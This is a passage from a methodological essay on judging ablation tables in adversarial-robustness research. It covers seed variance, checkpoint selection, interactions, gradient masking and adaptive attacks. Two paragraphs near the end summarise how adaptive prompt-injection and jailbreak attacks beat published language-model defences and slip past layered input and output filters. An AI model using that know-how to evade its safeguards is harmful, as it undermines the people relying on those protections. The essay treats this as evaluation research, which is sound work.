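| Four one-step methods, limit 2/255 | WRN-28-10 | 3 | 71.47 to 76.14 | 0.37 to 0.68 |

For standard adversarial training, a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.25 points across seeds seems typical. The one-step methods and SNAP vary about three times as much. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), which studies attacks that change only a few pixels, reports 0.2 to 0.7 points over three runs. These figures are rough because a standard deviation estimated from five runs is uncertain by about a third.

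With a seed deviation of $s$ and $n$ runs per row, the standard error of a drop is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

For single runs with $s = 0.23$, the standard error of a difference between two rows is 0.33 points, so a drop needs to exceed about 0.65. With $s = 0.6$, the standard error is 0.85 and the threshold is about 1.7. The larger value of $s$ is the better guide to the removal table of Zhao and colleagues, because it concerns a one-step method. If each row is a single run, the table's drops of 2.23 and 1.73 points under PGD-10 are 2.6 and 2.0 standard errors. The 0.90-point drop for budget allocation and the 1.01-point gain under C&W from removing label adjustment are each only about one standard error.

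Self-distillation clearly beats plain adversarial training, with an average lead of 2.31 points and a standard error of about 0.11. The worst of the five self-distillation runs, at 54.73%, is above the best plain run, at 52.80%. One run per row would have been enough to detect a gap this large.

When the standard deviation is estimated from only a few runs, a threshold of two standard errors is slightly too low. Krishnamachari recommends taking the multiplier from Student's $t$ distribution instead, which gives 2.3 for two rows of five runs each. With $s = 0.23$, a drop between those rows must then be about 0.34 points or more to pass the threshold. Krishnamachari also sets ten seeds as a practical minimum.

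The test set and the seed overlap as sources of variation. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites work by Jordan (2023) on ordinary image classifiers, in which seeds that did better on one set of test images did no better on average on a second, with a correlation of only 3.1%. Much of the difference between seeds may therefore come from which borderline images each network happens to get right. The numbers for adversarial training fit this explanation. If two runs disagree on 8% of the images and each disagreement is a coin toss, the scores will scatter by 0.20 points, about the typical seed deviation.

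In that case, McNemar's test would already include most of the seed variation. The test fails when some runs are more accurate overall than others. Suppose two runs of the same method disagree on 8% of images, so that any difference above 0.55 points counts as significant. If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.23 points, the test would wrongly find a difference between two such runs about 9% of the time. With the 0.61 points measured for SNAP, it would do so about half the time.

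Seed variation can be far larger for other measures of robustness. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* studies whether a program can prove that no allowed perturbation changes a network's answer. Across ten seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of 28.8 points, and the best and worst differed by 83 points. The deviations in the table therefore can't be used for provable robustness.

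Bouthillier and colleagues simulated how often researchers reach the wrong conclusion when comparing two methods. When researchers compared one run of each method, using a threshold based on typical published improvements, they found a difference in about 10% of cases where there was none and missed about 75% of meaningful differences. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend estimating how often one method beats the other across paired runs, and requiring a win rate of at least 75% with a confidence interval that excludes 50%. For normally distributed scores, a 75% win rate corresponds to an average lead of about 0.95 standard deviations across seeds. With 50 runs per method, this rule missed about 30% of meaningful improvements and had a 5% false alarm rate.

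They also found that changing only the initial weights makes results look more precise than they are. Even 100 such runs never gave a more precise estimate than about two complete repetitions in which everything varied, including the search for settings. All the runs share the same tuned settings and data, so averaging them doesn't remove the chance effects of either.

### The attack and the checkpoint

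The attack's randomness is negligible by comparison. Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four fixed models, and the standard deviation was at most 0.018 points, or about two images on CIFAR-10. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (2021) reports 0.01 points for repeated runs of an attack that involves learning.

Differences between implementations matter more. Rice and colleagues measured a robust error of 42.3% for their large plain network with the attack settings from the TRADES paper, and 43.2% with their own version of PGD. A removal table that copies a row from another paper can therefore contain a difference of nearly a point that is unrelated to training. Croce and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet photographs varied by up to 0.16 points between versions of the same software library, probably because the versions resize images slightly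 differently.

The choice of checkpoint can introduce a systematic error as well as noise. If authors test every epoch on the test images and report the best score, that score is partly luck, and the method whose score fluctuates most gains most. Rice and colleagues give the standard deviation over the last five epochs for several regularisers, including 0.39 points with one explicit penalty on the weights, 0.79 with Cutout and 1.32 with MixUp. The best of five independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations above their mean, so reporting the best of those epochs would add about 0.5 points to the first method and 1.5 to MixUp. Some of that gain is real, since one checkpoint can be better than another, but the rest would disappear on new images.

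Choosing the checkpoint on held-out training images instead of test images raises the test error only slightly. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and chose the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on them. Its test error was 46.9%, against 46.7% for the best checkpoint chosen on the test images. A score on 1,000 images has a standard error of 1.6 points, but comparisons between checkpoints are more precise because all of them are scored on the same images, as in McNemar's test.

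Gowal and colleagues found adversarial training noisier than ordinary training, so they trained each setting twice in full and used 1,024 validation images both for early stopping and to choose between the two runs. Taking the better of two runs raises the expected score by at most 0.56 standard deviations across seeds, or about 0.13 points here. This gain cancels out when every row gets two runs, but it inflates every drop in the table if only the full method does.

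Choosing a checkpoint by robust accuracy can leave other scores unstable. In the ten runs of Gowal and colleagues without extra images, accuracy on unaltered images had a spread of 1.20 points, five times that of robust accuracy. This is likely because the chosen checkpoint comes from different points in training in different runs. A one-point change in accuracy on unaltered images in a removal table may therefore mean very little.

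### Why interactions need more runs

A drop is the difference between two scores, but an interaction combines four, each with its own error. With $n$ runs per row, its standard error is

$$\frac{2s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The standard error of the interaction is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a drop. Measuring the interaction as precisely as a drop takes twice as many runs per row and four rows instead of two, so four times as many runs in total. If ten runs in total measure a drop well enough, measuring the interaction takes forty.

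With single runs and $s = 0.23$, the error of an interaction is 0.46 points. The interaction between CutMix and weight averaging, at +4.19 points, is about nine times that error. The interactions between label smoothing and Softplus, at 0.24 to 0.60 points, are about as large as the error.

The TRADES results of Pang and colleagues show how this noise can affect a conclusion. They varied weight decay and the batch normalisation mode used when generating attacks for training. In "train" mode, the network rescales its outputs using the current batch of images, and in "eval" mode it uses stored averages. They tested WideResNet-34-10 at two perturbation limits, 0.031 and 8/255 (about 0.0314), which differ by roughly 1%.

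| Weight decay | Mode | AutoAttack, limit 0.031 | AutoAttack, limit 8/255 | No attack, limit 0.031 | No attack, limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | train | 51.52 | 50.94 | 83.86 | 84.50 |
| 0.0002 | eval | 51.85 | 51.54 | 85.17 | 85.17 |
| 0.0005 | train | 53.51 | 53.83 | 84.17 | 84.04 |
| 0.0005 | eval | 54.64 | 53.80 | 85.34 | 85.48 |

Pang and colleagues do not calculate the interaction, but it follows from the four AutoAttack scores in each column:

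$$54.64 - 53.51 - 51.85 + 51.52 = +0.80$$

$$53.80 - 53.83 - 51.54 + 50.94 = -0.63$$

The higher weight decay and eval mode can be treated as two components. At a limit of 0.031, removing the higher weight decay lowers the score by 2.79 points and removing eval mode lowers it by 1.13, and the combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains. At 8/255 (about 0.0314), replacing eval mode with train mode raises the score by 0.03 points, and the combined gain is smaller than the sum. An author could therefore call the pair complementary or redundant depending on which limit was used, though such a small difference in the limit should hardly matter.

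The accuracies without an attack help show where the difference comes from, because the limit used in testing cannot affect a network's accuracy on unaltered images. In three of the four rows, that accuracy differs between the limits, so those networks must come from separate training runs. In the second row it is 85.17% both times. Pang and colleagues may have tested one network at both limits, or the match may be a coincidence.

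The five-seed averages for the last row provide a check on one of the scores. The 54.64% is 0.36 points above the average for its limit, and the 53.80% is 0.14 below. Substituting the averages changes the interactions to +0.44 and −0.49, which removes a third of the disagreement. The remaining gap of 0.93 points is about two standard errors if the other rows vary as much as the last one. Chance could therefore plausibly explain the reversal, but the published runs are not enough to confirm it. Neither interaction is precise enough to support a claim about the pair.

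### Many rows in one table

A removal table contains several comparisons, so it is more likely than a single comparison to show a notable drop by chance. If none of three components has any effect and each drop is tested at the 5% level, at least one drop will appear real in up to 14% of tables, assuming independent comparisons. With three datasets and four attacks, the three components give 36 comparisons, and the figure rises to 84%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which for three drops raises the threshold from 2.0 to 2.4 standard errors. Bouthillier and colleagues note that such corrections become severe when there are many comparisons. Krishnamachari advises choosing one primary measure before running the experiment, which reduces the number of comparisons.

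The drops in a removal table are not independent, though, because authors subtract every reduced score from the same full-method score. A lucky run of the full method therefore enlarges every drop. Suppose again that none of three components has any effect and that each row is a single run. The four scores are then four draws from the same distribution, so the full method has a 25% chance of scoring highest. When it does, the table shows a drop in every row, which is the pattern from which authors infer complementarity. If the authors report the best of five runs for the full method and one run for each other row, the chance rises to 62.5%.

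If every drop has to pass its own 5% test, the claim that all the components help needs no further correction for multiple tests. If that claim is false, at least one component doesn't help, and its row has at most a 5% chance of passing by luck. However, this requirement makes it easier to miss a true claim. If each of three real drops has an 80% chance of passing, all three will pass only about half the time, assuming independence. A single failed test is therefore weak evidence that the component does nothing.

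### When datasets stand in for seeds

Authors who report one run per row often reply that the same pattern appears on several datasets, which is a reasonable argument. If the seed deviation $s$ is similar on every dataset, the average drop over $k$ datasets with $n$ runs per row has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/(nk)}$. One run per row on each of five datasets therefore measures the average drop as precisely as five runs per row on one dataset measure the drop there. In Rebuffi and colleagues' comparisons of CutMix and generated images, several of the seven interactions are tiny, but all are negative. If each were independently as likely to be positive as negative, all seven would share a sign with probability 1/64.

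A smaller example comes from *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, which adds other regularisers to TRADES on three datasets. The last two columns below are calculated from its AutoAttack scores. The second-to-last column shows the interaction between self-distillation and weight averaging, and the last shows the drop when adversarial weight perturbation is removed from a version with all three.

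| Dataset | Interaction | Drop without weight perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.74 | −0.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.21 | 0.52 |
| Tiny ImageNet | −0.34 | 0.31 |

With a seed deviation of 0.2 and single runs, each interaction has a standard error of 0.4 points, so none is convincing evidence of overlap on its own. Their average is −0.43 with a standard error of 0.23, which is stronger evidence but still short of the usual significance threshold. The drops for weight perturbation average 0.05 points. Either the component helps on some datasets and hurts on others, or the differences are mostly noise. Distinguishing these explanations would require more seeds on each dataset.

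Formal tests across datasets need more datasets than most machine-learning papers have, which is often only three to five. Bouthillier and colleagues discuss Demšar's (2006) recommendation to use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether one method wins the larger ones. With five datasets, the test cannot reach the 5% level even if the full method wins on all of them, because one method or the other would win all five by chance once in 16 cases. They also describe an alternative from Dror and colleagues (2017), which accepts a method only if it improves on every dataset after correction for multiple comparisons. This works better with few datasets, but it needs a reliable test on each one, and therefore several seeds.

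Results in different columns of a table can substitute for repeated runs with different seeds only when they come from separate training runs. The three attacks in the DiffuseDef table are run on the same trained models, as are PGD-10 and C&W in Zhao and colleagues' table, so a lucky training run can raise all of a model's scores together. Agreement across datasets also doesn't rule out errors repeated on every dataset, such as reporting the best of several seeds for the full method only.

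## Whether the score measures robustness

The fifth premise is that the score measures robustness. Because test attacks miss some adversarial examples, a component can raise the score either by removing such examples or by making the attack miss more of them. Let $r(K)$ be the true robust accuracy with the components in $K$, and $m_a(K)$ the share of images that survive attack $a$ although an adversarial example exists. The measured score is $r(K)+m_a(K)$, and the drop from removing component $i$ is

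$$\big[r(N)-r(N\setminus\{i\})\big]+\big[m_a(N)-m_a(N\setminus\{i\})\big]$$

The first bracket is the change in robustness, and the second is the change in missed images. A weak attack doesn't bias the comparison if it misses the same share of images in every row. If a component makes the attack miss more images, the drop in score when it is removed overstates how much robustness it adds. Running more seeds doesn't correct this, because the component interferes with the attack in the same way in every run.

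### How label smoothing misleads an attack

Gradient masking causes PGD to miss adversarial examples because the gradient of the loss is zero or points in an unhelpful direction. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes a simple case in networks that read marks on ballots. After training, these networks often gave one class a probability of exactly 1. Limited numerical precision then rounded the gradient to zero, so the attack had no direction to follow. An attack with a modified loss function avoided this problem.

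Label smoothing has a subtler effect. A network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. With ordinary labels, training always rewards a larger gap between the correct logit and the others. With targets of 0.91 and 0.01, the ideal gap is $\ln 91$, or about 4.5, and a larger one increases the loss. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) finds that this squeezing of the logits also shrinks the differences between their gradients. In a linear approximation, an attacker who can change each pixel value by $\varepsilon$ turns class $y$ into class $k$ if

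$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{z_y - z_k}{\lVert \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_k \rVert_1}$$

where $z_y$ and $z_k$ are the two logits. Smaller gradient differences raise the threshold, which makes the network look harder to attack. But squeezing also shrinks the numerator. Halving every logit would halve both parts of the fraction and leave the threshold and the predicted classes unchanged. Smoothing adds robustness in this approximation only if it shrinks the gradient differences more than the logit gap.

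PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a smaller gradient does not stop it by itself. A change of direction can. The gradient of the cross-entropy is $\sum_k (p_k-y_k)\nabla_x z_k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $y_k$ its original label. If a ten-class network has learned its smoothed targets exactly, this becomes

$$0.01\sum_{k\neq y}\big(\nabla_x z_k-\nabla_x z_y\big)$$

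With smoothing, all nine wrong classes have equal weight. The attack pushes a picture of a cat towards dog, ship and lorry at once, although each needs different pixel changes, so it may reach none of them. Without smoothing, the most likely wrong class usually dominates the sum.

*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested an ordinarily trained network with heavy label smoothing against transferred attacks, which are adversarial images made for one network and tried on another. Images made for a network without smoothing fooled the smoothed one, so it still had adversarial examples that its own gradients did not reveal. Two adversarially trained networks withstood the same images, but the test was easier for them because an ordinary network is a poor match for an adversarially trained one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends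 making transferred attacks on a network as similar as possible to the target.

### Label smoothing with adversarial training

Label smoothing fails as a defence on its own. It might still help when added to adversarial training, but it can also mask gradients. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) built Mask-AT, a form of adversarial training that uses label smoothing to mask gradients on purpose. The resulting network scored better against PGD and kept high accuracy on unaltered images.

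Pang and colleagues report that mild smoothing adds 0.5 to 1 point under strong attacks. Their attacks on ResNet-18 included SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs, and PGD with 1,000 steps and ten random starts. They ran PGD once with the cross-entropy loss and once with the C&W loss, which compares the correct class with the strongest wrong one.

| Smoothing | PGD-10 | PGD-1000, cross-entropy | PGD-1000, C&W loss | AutoAttack | SPSA |
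|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.58 | 52.31 | 50.55 | 48.51 | 61.69 |
| 0.1 | 54.04 | 52.85 | 50.59 | 48.76 | 61.92 |
| 0.2 | 54.22 | 52.92 | 50.90 | 49.20 | 61.93 |
| 0.3 | 54.34 | 53.02 | 50.85 | 49.24 | 61.79 |
| 0.4 | 54.13 | 52.96 | 50.44 | 48.83 | 61.53 |

At a smoothing strength of 0.3, smoothing gains 0.71 points against the attack that uses the cross-entropy and 0.30 against the one that uses the C&W loss. At 0.4, it gains 0.65 points against the first and loses 0.11 against the second. All columns are for the same networks, so training noise cannot explain why they disagree. The disagreement is consistent with the equal weighting of wrong classes, which affects the cross-entropy but not the C&W loss. Under AutoAttack, the strongest test here, the gain at 0.3 is still 0.73 points, so most of the benefit at that setting is probably real, though it is barely larger than the chance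 variation between two single runs.

### Drops that change with the attack

How much a component lowers robust accuracy can also depend on the attack, even when nothing hides the gradient. Pang and colleagues tested a technique that stops the training attack soon after it fools the network, so that the network trains on milder adversarial examples. A tolerance sets how many extra steps the attack may take after that. It allows only a few, and it rises by one at each of two chosen epochs. The table shows the change from ordinary adversarial training.

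| Network | Epochs at which tolerance rises | No attack | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 40, 70 | +4.00 | −0.93 | −1.91 |
| ResNet-18 | 40, 100 | +4.04 | −0.36 | −2.47 |
| ResNet-18 | 60, 100 | +3.15 | −0.68 | −2.55 |
| WRN-34-10 | 40, 70 | +2.22 | −0.54 | −2.00 |
| WRN-34-10 | 40, 100 | +2.18 | −1.11 | −2.75 |
| WRN-34-10 | 60, 100 | +2.74 | −0.19 | −2.38 |

Training ResNet-18 on weaker attacks raises its ordinary accuracy by 3 to 4 points. Its robust accuracy falls by less than one point when measured with PGD-10, but by 1.9 to 2.6 points when measured with AutoAttack. This is probably because a network trained on weaker attacks learns to resist weak attacks, such as PGD-10.

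The differences are much larger for defences that alter the input at test time. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen published defences they re-examined. One of these, Mixup Inference, blends each input with images that the network assigns to other classes and averages the outputs over 15 blends. The underlying network was adversarially trained and had 42.5% robust accuracy without the blending.

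| Attack on the full method | With blending | Without blending | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the blending | 63.4 | 42.5 | 20.9 |
| Adaptive attack in the original paper | about 57 | 42.5 | about 14.5 |
| Follows gradients through the blending | 43.9 | 42.5 | 1.4 |

The original adaptive attack averaged several perturbations, each computed without accounting for the blending. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in every gradient computation. Almost all of the drop disappeared, and they thought more steps or repetitions would probably lower the 43.9% further.

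In another case, a better attack reverses the apparent effect of removing a component. ME-Net deletes random pixels, reconstructs the image and classifies it. Combined with adversarial training, it had 50% robust accuracy under the attack from its own paper. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step, and accuracy fell to 32%. The same network design achieves over 40% with adversarial training alone. Removing ME-Net from the combination therefore appears to lower robust accuracy by up to 10 points under the original attack, but raises it by at least 8 under the better one. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used during training was too weak to find the worst adversarial examples for the combined defence.

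*ROPUST* (Cappelli, Launay and colleagues, 2021) replaces the final classifier of adversarially trained networks. The new classifier reduces the network's features to binary values and passes them through an optical device, which multiplies them by a large random matrix and squares the result. Nobody knows the entries of the matrix, so an attacker can't compute exact gradients. Ordinary training needs those gradients too, so Cappelli and colleagues instead used direct feedback alignment, which sends the error back through a different random matrix.

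Cappelli and colleagues removed components one at a time in a simulation. Under a gradient attack, robust accuracy fell sharply when the attacker knew the matrix or when ordinary training replaced the substitute, a change that also removed the binary step. Removing only the binary step or only the squaring had no effect. Under the gradient-free Square Attack, no component accounted for the improvement over the original network. Retraining an ordinary final layer from scratch on unaltered images gave the same improvement, which they could not explain.

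If the trained weights stay the same, revealing the matrix doesn't change any predictions. True robust accuracy is therefore the same in both rows, and the whole drop under the gradient attack comes from images that the attack missed when the matrix was hidden. Hiding the matrix may still be useful protection if it stays secret. Carlini and colleagues accept secrets that a defender can easily replace and an attacker can't extract through queries. Cappelli and colleagues tried to reconstruct the matrix from the device's outputs, and the best known methods did not recover enough of it to bring accuracy down to the original network's level. The Square Attack result is a bigger problem for the removal table, because the improvement came from something that every version shared.

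### Ablation as a test of the attack

Carlini and colleagues include ablation in their checklist for evaluating defences. They ask authors to test the defence with combinations of components removed, to attack a similar undefended model and, if the defence uses several techniques, to "argue why they combine usefully". A table that removes one component at a time covers only part of what they ask for.

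Carlini and colleagues use ablation mainly to test the attack. A defence often needs changes that are not meant to protect the model, such as an extra layer that compensates for a side effect. They advise removing all the protective components, keeping these other changes, and attacking the resulting model. If it still looks robust, the other changes have probably broken the attack, which would make the scores in the remaining rows unreliable too. They suggest a similar test for adjustable constants, in which a deliberately bad value should make the model vulnerable.

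DiffuseDef, the text defence, has an ablation row close to such a control. The defence adds random noise at test time, and Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that attacks without gradients often fail against randomised models. Without denoising, DiffuseDef still averages noisy copies, but its accuracy under TextFooler is 57.1%, only slightly above the 54.7% for adversarial training alone. The noise alone therefore seems to hinder the attack very little. An attack designed for the denoiser could still do better than TextFooler.

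A complex defence may depend on one part that an attacker can target directly. Tramèr and colleagues examined a classifier that ran three networks and added four terms to get a score for each class. They found that only one term, a cross-entropy, varied much between classes. An attack on that term alone reduced accuracy to below 5% on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. An attack on all four terms together is harder to optimise. Each term could therefore obstruct the attack without making the classifier more robust, and removing it would then lower the accuracy under attack reported in a removal table.

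Another defence combined many networks through an error-correcting code. Its code included operations that made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues bypassed these operations, changed the loss and repeated the attack for each wrong class, which reduced accuracy from 57% to under 5%. The original paper had reported nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel value by half its range. This was a warning sign, because such an attacker can turn any image plain grey, leaving a ten-class model to guess with 10% accuracy.

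Ablation can also show where the remaining robustness comes from. Tramèr and colleagues took a version of ME-Net without adversarial training, removed its image processing at test time, and attacked the classifier alone. They could not reduce its accuracy below 10%, compared with 15% for the full defence. Training on damaged and reconstructed images had apparently made the classifier slightly robust, so they concluded that a better attack on the full defence would reduce accuracy only a little further.

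### Checks for gradient masking

A common check for gradient masking is to run the attack for more steps. *MemLoss* (2025) reports 52.23% robust accuracy after 40 PGD steps and 52.10% after both 500 and 1,000, and infers that masking is not a problem. These results show that the attack has converged, but a different attack may lower the accuracy further. Pang and colleagues' unsmoothed ResNet-18 kept 52.31% accuracy after 1,000 PGD steps with ten random starts, 3.80 points more than under AutoAttack.

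Carlini and colleagues also recommend comparing a gradient attack with one that needs no gradients. The gradient attack has more information, so if it does worse, something is probably hiding the gradient. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) ran this check on many models and found gradient masking in one type. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because the gradient-free attack can itself be weak. On Pang and colleagues' unsmoothed network, the gradient-free attack SPSA left 61.69% accuracy, which would not have revealed that the accuracy measured with PGD-1000 was several points too high.

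A larger perturbation limit gives a third check. *Keep It Real* (2025) studies defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. With a generous limit and 400 PGD steps, every model except Hyperprior failed, so the paper attributes Hyperprior's apparent robustness to masking. The paper also compares versions with more and less realistic reconstructions. More realism raised robust accuracy, while the shape of the loss around the images suggested about the same amount of masking in both versions. A removal table needs the same comparison of masking between its rows, because masking distorts a drop in accuracy only to the extent that it differs between them.

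Carlini and colleagues also recommend combining attacks image by image, counting an image as robust only if every attack on it fails. This gives each row one score instead of several that may disagree, as the PGD-10 and C&W scores do in the table by Zhao and colleagues.

### Whether each row needs its own attack

An attack designed for the full method may work poorly against a reduced version. Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2020) adapted their attacks to every row of the ablation table in *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations*. Their defence compares each small patch of an image with 500 learned patterns and keeps the 50 strongest matches. It then drops 95% of these at random and quantises the rest, keeping little more than their signs. A decoder turns the result back into an image-sized input for an ordinary classifier.

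They retrained the decoder and classifier for each removal. The white-box attack in the table follows approximate gradients through the defence. The transferred attack uses a version of the defence whose decoder learned to reconstruct the original image. The last column, added here, gives the lower of the two scores.

| Version | No attack | White-box | Transferred | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
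| Full method | 80.06 | 61.28 | 39.53 | 39.53 |
| Without quantisation | 81.68 | 38.48 | 37.95 | 37.95 |
| Without random dropping | 76.93 | 76.61 | 34.68 | 34.68 |
| Without selecting the strongest matches | 65.72 | 23.35 | 29.95 | 23.35 |

Quantisation appears to add 22.80 points of accuracy under the white-box attack but only 1.58 under the transferred one. Random dropping appears to lower accuracy by 15.33 points under the white-box attack but raise it by 4.85 under the transferred one. Without random dropping, the white-box attack lowers accuracy by only 0.32 points, while the transferred attack lowers it by more than 42. Quantisation probably blocks the gradient almost completely when there is no randomness to average over. When the lower of the two scores is used, every component still helps, as Bakiskan and colleagues concluded, but quantisation becomes a minor component rather than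 a major one.

The full method averages ten random passes over each image, which raised ordinary accuracy by up to 5 points in tests. Removing random dropping makes all ten passes identical, so it also removes the benefit of averaging.

Bakiskan and colleagues made transferred attacks from all four versions, tried them on every row and reported each row's lowest score. In three of the four rows, the strongest attack came from the version without quantisation. An attack built for one row can therefore be the strongest on another, and sharing attacks between rows requires no extra training of the defence.

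The same attack can fail more often in one row than in another, as the Mixup Inference results show, so using it throughout does not guarantee a fair comparison. But adapting the attack to each row changes how the table measures robustness from row to row. Adapting it also takes judgement, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that it cannot be automated. Authors have little incentive to attack their full method as hard as the reduced versions, and this unequal effort overstates every drop in score from removing a component.

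Weight averaging and label smoothing leave an ordinary network at test time, so AutoAttack, backed by the checks above, is usually a reasonable test for every row. Components that blend, compress, randomise or reject inputs need an attack that takes them into account.

### What a cheaper test loses

One reason removal tables often rely on PGD-10 is that AutoAttack takes a lot of computation. In *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues ablated AutoAttack itself by adding its four attacks one at a time. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested three robust models and a fourth that relies on obfuscated gradients. The table shows the percentage of images for which the attacks found an adversarial example, at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

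| Model | Auto-PGD | + targeted Auto-PGD | + FAB | + Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 28.6 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 32.2 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 38.8 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 41.4 |
| XCiT-L12 | 40.3 | 41.8 | 41.9 | 41.9 |
| Sparse ResNet-18, obfuscated gradients | 64.3 | 75.6 | 75.6 | 86.5 |

On the three robust models, the two versions of Auto-PGD find almost all the adversarial examples that the full sequence finds. Stopping after them on WRN-28-10 reduces the number of queries per image from 6,683 to 1,440. On the model with obfuscated gradients, Square Attack finds another 10.9%. Starting from random points and averaging over transformations made little difference on the three robust models.

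Stopping after the first attack is riskier. It misses 3.6 points on WRN-28-10 and 1.6 on XCiT-L12, so a comparison between the two would be off by 2 points, which is as large as many of the drops in removal tables. The two-attack version avoids this for models without masking, but an author testing whether a component masks gradients can't assume that it doesn't. Running Square Attack on a sample of the surviving images in each row is a sensible compromise. If it breaks none of 300 randomly chosen survivors, it would probably break fewer than 1% of all the survivors.

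The table by Melis and colleagues is cumulative, so it supports leaving FAB out of this sequence but gives little evidence of how strong FAB is alone.

### Recent re-evaluations

These problems persist in newer work. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites research which found that certain training settings trigger masking that inflates TRADES scores. A row that replaces TRADES with the plain loss might therefore change the amount of masking as well as the robustness. The review also cites a finding that tests of diffusion-based defences, which remove perturbations by adding noise and then denoising, had computed gradients incorrectly.

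The same pattern has appeared with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) re-evaluated 12 defences against prompt injections and against jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety training. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Human testers succeeded in every scenario they tried, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none.

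Developers often combine several safeguards for a language model, such as a filter on requests and another on replies. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tests its defence with an attacking language model that revises its prompts after reading each reply, because fixed prompts don't adapt to the defence. On fixed prompts, two filters may fail independently, so adding the second greatly reduces the number of prompts that get through. An attacker who revises prompts looks for ones that pass both filters, so an ablation may then show a much smaller gain from the second filter.

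*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) therefore tests each safeguard in a combination against an adversary that knows the defence it faces. An adaptive attack on one safeguard was beyond the paper's budget, and the paper states this alongside the results. A removal table could likewise mark the rows where the attack was not adapted.

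## What a table says about mechanism and other settings

The sixth premise is that the result holds beyond the setup that produced it. Authors often go beyond their removal table to explain why the components work together or to recommend them for other networks and datasets. The explanation matters for the strongest sense of "complementary", in which the components work through different mechanisms. It also affects the recommendation, because a component that helps only by reducing robust overfitting should help little where robust overfitting doesn't occur.

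### Where a component acts and what it changes

Chen and colleagues say that distillation smooths the logits and averaging smooths the weights. This correctly describes where each component enters the training program, but the two could still have the same effect. Softer targets change the gradients, which change the weights, so a component that acts on the labels can also flatten the loss around the weights. Readers can't tell from a drop in accuracy which route produced it.

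A better test of mechanism measures an effect that precedes the final score. Suppose the proposed explanation is that component A stops the network from memorising its training images and B works in some other way. Adding A should then reduce memorisation, and adding B should leave it about the same, even though both raise robust accuracy. If B also reduces memorisation, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. It also helps to find a quantity that B changes and A does not, since otherwise B might be a weaker version of A.

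### The robust generalisation gap

*Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) reports the robust generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy on the training images minus robust accuracy on the test images. The method uses a running average of the network's weights as a teacher. A consistency loss penalises the squared difference between the network's output probabilities on an attacked image and the teacher's on the unaltered image. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method reduced the gap from 42.05 to 17.41 points, measured under PGD-10 at the last checkpoint, and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.96% to 50.75%.

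Zhang and colleagues compared the averaged teacher with the unaveraged student to separate the effects of the consistency loss and averaging. The gap was almost the same for both, and far smaller than in plain adversarial training. The teacher was more robust soon after the first cut in the learning rate, but the student was nearly as robust by the end of training. They concluded that the consistency loss reduces robust overfitting and that averaging mainly adds a little accuracy.

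The evidence for the consistency loss is good. In another experiment, the network served as its own teacher, without averaging, and the gap was still much smaller than in plain training. The evidence about averaging is weaker. The student seems to come from the same run as the teacher, so it had learned from averaged targets, and the comparison removed averaging only at test time. When Zhang and colleagues raised the averaging rate from 0.90 to 0.999, the gap shrank, so averaging did affect overfitting through the targets it supplied.

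*MEAT* (2024) tests averaging without a consistency loss, which the comparison also needs. Averaging raised the best robust accuracy of plain adversarial training, but robust accuracy then fell as fast as it did without averaging. Rebuffi and colleagues found that averaging still helps when extra images have eliminated robust overfitting. Both results suggest that averaging alone helps in some way other than by preventing overfitting.

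A smaller gap isn't always an improvement, because a network can also narrow it by fitting the training images less well. When Zhang and colleagues phased in the consistency loss from the first epoch instead of the 100th, the gap fell from 17.41 to 13.23 points, but accuracy under AutoAttack also fell, from 50.75% to 49.63%. When they added a rival consistency method to TRADES, the gap more than halved, from 26.17 to 12.25 points, but accuracy under AutoAttack dropped slightly, from 49.57% to 49.34%.

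Measurements like these can also count against a claim that components work through different mechanisms. *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization* (2024) combines a consistency loss with periodically erasing some of the network's weights at random and relearning them. In its cumulative table, both steps reduce the difference between the best and last robust accuracy, which ends at −0.22 points. The paper calls every component essential, but the effects of these two at least partly overlap.

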